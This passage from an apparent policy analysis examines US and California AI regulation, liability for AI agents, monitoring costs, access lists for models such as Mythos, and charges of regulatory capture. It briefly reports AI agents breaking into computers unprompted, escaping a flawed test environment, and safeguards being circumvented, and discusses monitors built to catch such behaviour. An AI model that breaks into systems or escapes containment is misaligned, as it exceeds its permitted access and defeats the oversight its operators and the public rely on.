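Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, directs the government to use existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. These laws generally require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. A programmer who told an AI agent to break into a supplier's server could meet that requirement. If the agent did it without being told to, prosecutors might find nobody who had intended the crime.

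California's suit against OpenAI avoids this difficulty by focusing on the company's own conduct. The state filed it on 16 November, after several states demanded answers about the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, a wrong that affects the community at large. California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its controls. The state seeks financial penalties and a court order to stop the risky practices.

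OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). That may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its rivals. But if the whole industry knew of the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. California has not yet proved its allegations.

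OpenAI built the models, ran the tests and controlled the environment, so the court hearing the suit does not have to divide responsibility between a developer and a customer. A court would have to do that in a case involving the payroll company. A sensible rule would hold the developer liable if its model exceeded clear limits, and the customer liable if it gave the agent unnecessary access. A court could apply that rule only if it had logs of what each party did, which is another reason to require them.

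### Cost, secrecy and research freedom

Monitoring agents can be expensive. To look for incidents it had missed, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. The METR and Redwood Research investigators used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to study a single incident. A small company could not match this, and a rule requiring it to do so would keep small companies from using agents at all. But costs can depend on what an agent can access. The payroll company mostly needs records that its bank and database already keep. A developer that launches tens of thousands of hacking agents at once has a much weaker claim that it cannot afford to monitor them.

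Developers also worry that sharing logs will reveal how they train their models. OpenAI let the investigators quote only thirty excerpts of its models' raw reasoning, and it removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. But it showed them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The investigators wrote that, apart from exceptions noted in their report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Confidential access can protect trade secrets and still produce a useful public report.

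That arrangement depended on OpenAI's consent. As Platformer pointed out, no rule required the company to publish so much detail. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about this. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and would prefer independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, but it cannot require either.

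The objection about research freedom is harder to answer, because some tests require removing a model's safeguards or connecting it to the real internet. Requiring officials to approve each experiment could delay work that reveals dangers. A containment rule would interfere less, because developers could still run any test on an isolated network. They would need permission and continuous monitoring only when they connected a model without safeguards to outside systems. Anthropic says its new monitors reliably catch and block the behaviour seen in its break-ins, but it developed them after those incidents and expects that its tests still have gaps.

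## Do access rules favour the largest developers and cloud companies?

Isolated test networks, outside auditors and constant monitoring all cost money, which rich developers can afford more easily than poor ones. Rules meant to restrict the leading AI companies might therefore protect them from smaller rivals. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. So far, though, the American rules have visibly cost the leaders sales. Anthropic had to switch off two models for 18 days, and OpenAI could sell GPT-5.6 only to selected partners for 13 days.

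### What developers and cloud companies want

A developer earns most from a model while nobody else sells one as good, so it wants to launch quickly. But a developer that is already ahead may also gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Dario Amodei called for slower development in September. The company was preparing to go public and had reported two consecutive profitable quarters. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Amodei has since said Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Such a delay does set a developer back, but it harms the leader less than it would harm any other developer.

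The hyperscalers have more complicated interests, because they invest in developers, supply their computing power, resell their models and compete with them.

| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in a developer | Anthropic: $8 billion invested, valued at $60.6 billion by February 2026 | OpenAI: about 27%, valued at about $135 billion in October 2025 | Anthropic: 14%, according to court filings reported in early 2025 |
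| Computing supplied | Anthropic's main cloud and training partner | OpenAI committed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of cloud services | Supplies Anthropic with its own AI chips |
| Competing models | Nova | MAI | Gemini |

The Amazon figures come from Grogan, who notes that Amazon valued its stake using its own assumptions because Anthropic's shares had no market price. Microsoft also depends heavily on its partner OpenAI, which accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion in contracted future commercial revenue that Microsoft reported in January 2026. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle also share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

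These ties make a large cloud company less vulnerable to an access rule than a developer. If the government holds back a Claude model, Amazon's stake in Anthropic may lose value, but Amazon's cloud customers can switch to another model without leaving Amazon. Anthropic has only its own models to offer. Amazon and Microsoft also signed July's open letter supporting open-weight models, and both earn money by renting out the computers that run such models.

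A company with so many roles can have conflicting interests in a single decision. Experts at Amazon reportedly found the way around Fable 5's safeguards in June. By raising the alarm, Amazon stood to lose as an investor in Anthropic but might have gained as a rival, so it is hard to infer its motive from its commercial interests.

### Seeing the rules first

The White House showed its unpublished August framework to selected companies but generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the talks, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

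A company that has read the terms can prepare for them. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a model under review must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. An invited developer can build that environment while it trains the model, but a newcomer might learn of the requirement only after finishing its model and lose weeks building the environment then.

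Few newcomers are in that position yet. Axios reported that developers with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework, and open-weight models are exempt. Most of the companies that don't know the rules' details are therefore not yet bound by them, but they may still have trouble telling an investor when they could sell a stronger model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that sharing the terms with only the largest companies could entrench their models.

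Unequal access to the text is well documented, but nobody has shown that it helped any company win sales. Officials could easily end this unequal access by publishing everything except the classified test.

### A place on the trusted-partner list

Early access to a strong model can be valuable to a business. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that a place on the whitelist "may be one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A software company on the list can fix its product before competitors fix theirs, and advertise that it has done so.

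Large companies had an advantage before officials became involved. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia were among the first organisations to receive Mythos. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* notes that developers often put major business customers on their access lists. Developers had a commercial reason to please those customers and a security reason to protect widely used software.

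CNBC's sources said in July that the government was taking over the choice of partners, though the White House denies that it approves releases. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, described the Gold Eagle clearinghouse as a central body with authority to decide who gets new models. If that is accurate, the office that collects reports of software flaws would also control commercially valuable access to new models.

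Amazon, Microsoft and Google build competing models, so early access could benefit them in a way it could not benefit a bank on the same list. Their engineers get weeks to study a rival's best system. Even if a contract forbids them to train on the model's answers, they can still learn what it does well. This is an inference from their position, not evidence that any of them misused Mythos.

A list based only on security would also include many of these companies, because so many people depend on their software. Favouritism would be easier to see among lesser-known suppliers. If two companies sell software to hospitals and only the larger gets early access, officials should be able to explain why. They could publish the number of partners by size and industry without naming them.

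Official discretion can also hurt a large company, because political favour could matter more than size. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that vague criteria could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*.

### The objection to 70 more Mythos users

In April 2026 about 50 organisations were using Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Anthropic proposed adding roughly 70 more, but the White House objected. The Wall Street Journal first reported the objection, and an administration official confirmed it on 29 April, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore.

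Officials gave two reasons for opposing the expansion, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The first was the risk of misuse. A small group in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, so officials had grounds to doubt that Anthropic could control a larger group.

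The second reason was that officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve about 120 organisations without making the model less useful to the government, whose users included the NSA. David Sacks and others believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic had made new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom for more capacity, but it would take time to arrive.

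Anthropic disagreed. A spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional users with the government. Outsiders could not easily tell who was right without figures for Mythos' capacity and use. The Next Web linked Anthropic's fundraising plans partly to the cost of running Mythos at scale, which suggests that capacity would limit a much wider release even if it did not prevent this one.

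If the existing capacity was fully used and shared equally, going from 50 organisations to 120 would cut each share by 58%. But a cloud customer that can't tolerate such a cut normally pays for reserved capacity. Anthropic could have set aside a fixed amount for the NSA and divided the rest among the other organisations. The shortage was therefore a good reason to reserve capacity for the government, but a weak one for excluding 70 organisations. The security objection was stronger, because adding partners increases the risk of a leak.

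On 2 June, about five weeks after the objection, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, more than twice the number in the plan officials had opposed. Anthropic may have obtained more capacity, or officials may have relented. The export controls took effect ten days later. When the Commerce Department partly lifted them on 26 June, it cleared more than 100 American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026).

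The government was not fully ready to use the capacity it wanted to protect. On 10 June, technology leaders at federal agencies said they had no clear direction from the White House on how to get and use Mythos (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*).

The original partners, including three large cloud companies, kept their access while the 70 candidates waited. Reports show that the partners had more time with the model, but not how much they benefited from it. Companies with their own chips could gain a larger advantage if officials kept judging access plans by computing capacity. Google could move its own chips to a government customer, while Anthropic would have to rent more from Google or Amazon, which would know that Anthropic needed the capacity to satisfy the White House.

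### Compliance costs

In November, Amodei proposed audits, embedded evaluators and a waiting period. Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote in response, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," VandeHei and Allen report. He argued that such rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

A fixed cost matters less to a company that spends more on its models. Suppose a review costs $5 million in secure storage, logging and staff time. According to Grogan, Amodei said in 2024 that frontier models then in development would cost about $1 billion each to train. The review would add 0.5% to that cost. For a company that adapts an existing model for $500,000, the same review would cost ten times as much as the adaptation.

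The June order would rarely apply to the second company, because it covers only models with unusually strong cyber abilities. A company that can pay to train a frontier model from scratch can usually also pay for a review. That argument would be weaker if training became cheaper. DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million to train R1, though that figure excluded earlier research and hardware purchases. If a newcomer could match the best closed models for that amount, a $5 million review would nearly double its costs.

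Sacks is therefore right about fixed costs in general, but American rules have so far put most of those costs on companies that can afford them. Congress could keep the costs from shifting to small developers by tying duties to a model's dangerous abilities and paying for those developers' tests.

### How much of a lead a review takes

If a developer finishes a model three months before its closest rival finishes an equal one, a 30-day government review of only the first model would cut the developer's lead by a third. The same review would cut a one-year lead by only a twelfth. The next table adds an illustrative 30-day partner stage, during which the developer can sell only to selected customers.

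| Lead over an unreviewed rival | Share lost to a 30-day review | Share lost with a 30-day partner stage as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | The rival reaches the public a month earlier |
| 3 months | 33% | 67% |
| 4 months | 25% | 50% |
| 7 months | 14% | 29% |
| 12 months | 8% | 17% |

Leads at the frontier can be short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos on cybersecurity tests within weeks. The four- and seven-month rows match the British estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cyber skills. A 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of a leading closed developer's lead over those models.

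If both companies face a review of the same length, both launch 30 days late and the lead between them doesn't change. The rule therefore mostly helps competitors outside the review, including open-weight developers and any closed developer that declines to volunteer. This is nearly the opposite of what Sacks fears. The partner stage costs less than the table suggests if the selected customers also pay the most.

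Google's releases show how differently a review can affect a developer that releases models frequently. The independent tester Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. If the four were evenly spaced, Google released one about every 16 days. If each had needed a 30-day review, and there were enough reviewers to work on several models at once, each would have arrived 30 days late but the gaps between them would have stayed the same. On average, nearly two models would have been under review at a time.

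If reviewers could handle only one model at a time, the delays would have grown from 30 days for the first model to 71 for the fourth. Google would probably have combined some of the releases, since a model would still have been waiting when its replacement was ready. The framework's limits on employees' access could do more harm than the delays if they apply to the developer's own researchers, because Google's staff would nearly always have had restricted access to its newest work.

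A delay also does less harm to a company with many products. While one model is held up, Google can sell others, along with advertising and cloud services. A start-up with a single product might have nothing new to sell for a month and still have to pay its staff.

### Selling agents through a cloud

Rules for agents may help large cloud companies more than rules on model release do. A company that wants its payroll agent to have a separate login, limited permissions and a reliable log can buy all three from the cloud provider that sells it the agent. Moving the agent to another provider may then be difficult, because the permissions and records would have to move too.

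Competition authorities had similar worries before agents became common. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It found that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the cloud infrastructure market.

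An access rule could strengthen the position of large cloud companies without mentioning them. A small developer that needs a high-security environment for a government review may have to rent one from a cloud company that sells a competing model. It is too early to say whether this has happened. Common technical standards for agents' identities and logs, like those NIST is working on, would make it easier for customers to switch providers.

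### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, well before the 2026 rules, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

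In August 2026 Sacks called a proposed industry body, similar to the one that oversees stockbrokers, a "Trojan horse". He predicted that its voluntary standards would become mandatory and put open models at a disadvantage, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). That spring, the newsletter article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* had warned that pre-release tests might help leading developers thwart open-source competitors, and that the tests would slow American developers down. Both could be true, but the leading developers would benefit overall only if they gained more from weaker open-source competition than they lost from the delay.

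The present rules do not look like a plan by the leading closed developers to suppress competition. The framework applies to the most capable closed models but not to open-weight ones, including some of those developers' cheapest competitors. California's heaviest duties also apply only to companies with large revenues.

Industry lobbyists had asked for something milder than a licensing system. Three of them said in May that they accepted government testing if it was voluntary and run by CAISI, according to Politico's *White House's 'lack of organization' has AI lobbyists fretting* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing sources at top AI companies, similarly reported that the labs saw cooperation as a way to avoid "more draconian steps".

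Amodei replies that the effect of regulation depends on its content. He said his company works hard to propose rules that would slow frontier developers down, according to Fortune (2026). His November proposals partly support this claim. They include a wait before a much stronger model can be used to build the next one, which would burden the companies that have the strongest models.

Anthropic's October draft bill, which would have overridden state laws and made dangerous models hard to block, supports him less. An industry can capture regulation by keeping it weak or by making compliance too expensive for newcomers, and the draft is better evidence of keeping regulation weak than of shutting out newcomers.

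If officials extended the framework to open models, a university group that gives away its weights would have no sales revenue to pay for an audit. Sacks' warning would be much more persuasive in that case, unless the government paid for the tests. Safety advocates would answer that exempting small companies altogether is not a solution, because a small developer can still release a dangerous model.

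Everyone in this dispute has a stake in the outcome. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups tend to gain from light rules. A rule's content and its effect on new competitors are better evidence of regulatory capture than the wealth of whoever proposed it.

### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities have examined partnerships between cloud companies and developers more than they have examined access rules. In 2024 the CMA decided that it could not review Amazon's partnership with Anthropic because the deal did not meet the legal thresholds for a merger inquiry. It also found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it, so it closed that case too. These decisions were mostly about whether the deals counted as mergers, so they did not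 establish that the partnerships were harmless.

In July 2025 investigators in the CMA's cloud inquiry recommended that the authority consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose special rules on them. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether to treat the two companies' cloud services as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. Special rules could make it easier for customers to switch clouds, which would also reduce Amazon's and Microsoft's advantage in selling agents.

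Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the US Federal Trade Commission had opened a broad investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud and AI businesses. In the case over Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its AI investments. It dropped that demand in March 2025, which let Google keep its stake in Anthropic. The judge later barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app.

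All of these cases began before Executive Order 14409, so they could not have tested whether a government list of partners distorts competition. Under antitrust law, rivals that privately agreed to delay their products could also face a claim of illegal collusion, even if they did it for safety. A statute that set the delay would reduce that risk, so careful developers have a legitimate reason to ask for one.

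Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. He could use that position to warn colleagues when a safety rule would shut out competitors. But he may have to judge the competitive effects of arrangements he helped make.

Officials and companies already hold much of the information needed to test the claims that remain inferences:

| Possible advantage | What the public evidence shows | What remains an inference | What would help settle it |
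|---|---|---|---|
| Early sight of the framework | Selected companies saw it; most small ones did not | They launched sooner or won customers | Preparation time and launch delays for invited and uninvited developers |
| A place on the partner list | Large technology companies got Mythos first | They gained sales or insight into a rival | Selection criteria, and partners' sales before and after |
| Fixed costs | Reviews require secure storage and logs | The cost keeps newcomers out | Spending on reviews by size of developer |
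| Priority for computing power | Officials cited government use in opposing 70 new users | Developers with more capacity get better treatment | Mythos capacity and use in April, and later decisions on other developers |
| Control of the cloud | Hyperscalers supply, own part of and compete with developers | Access rules tie customers more closely to them | Switching rates before and after rules on agents |
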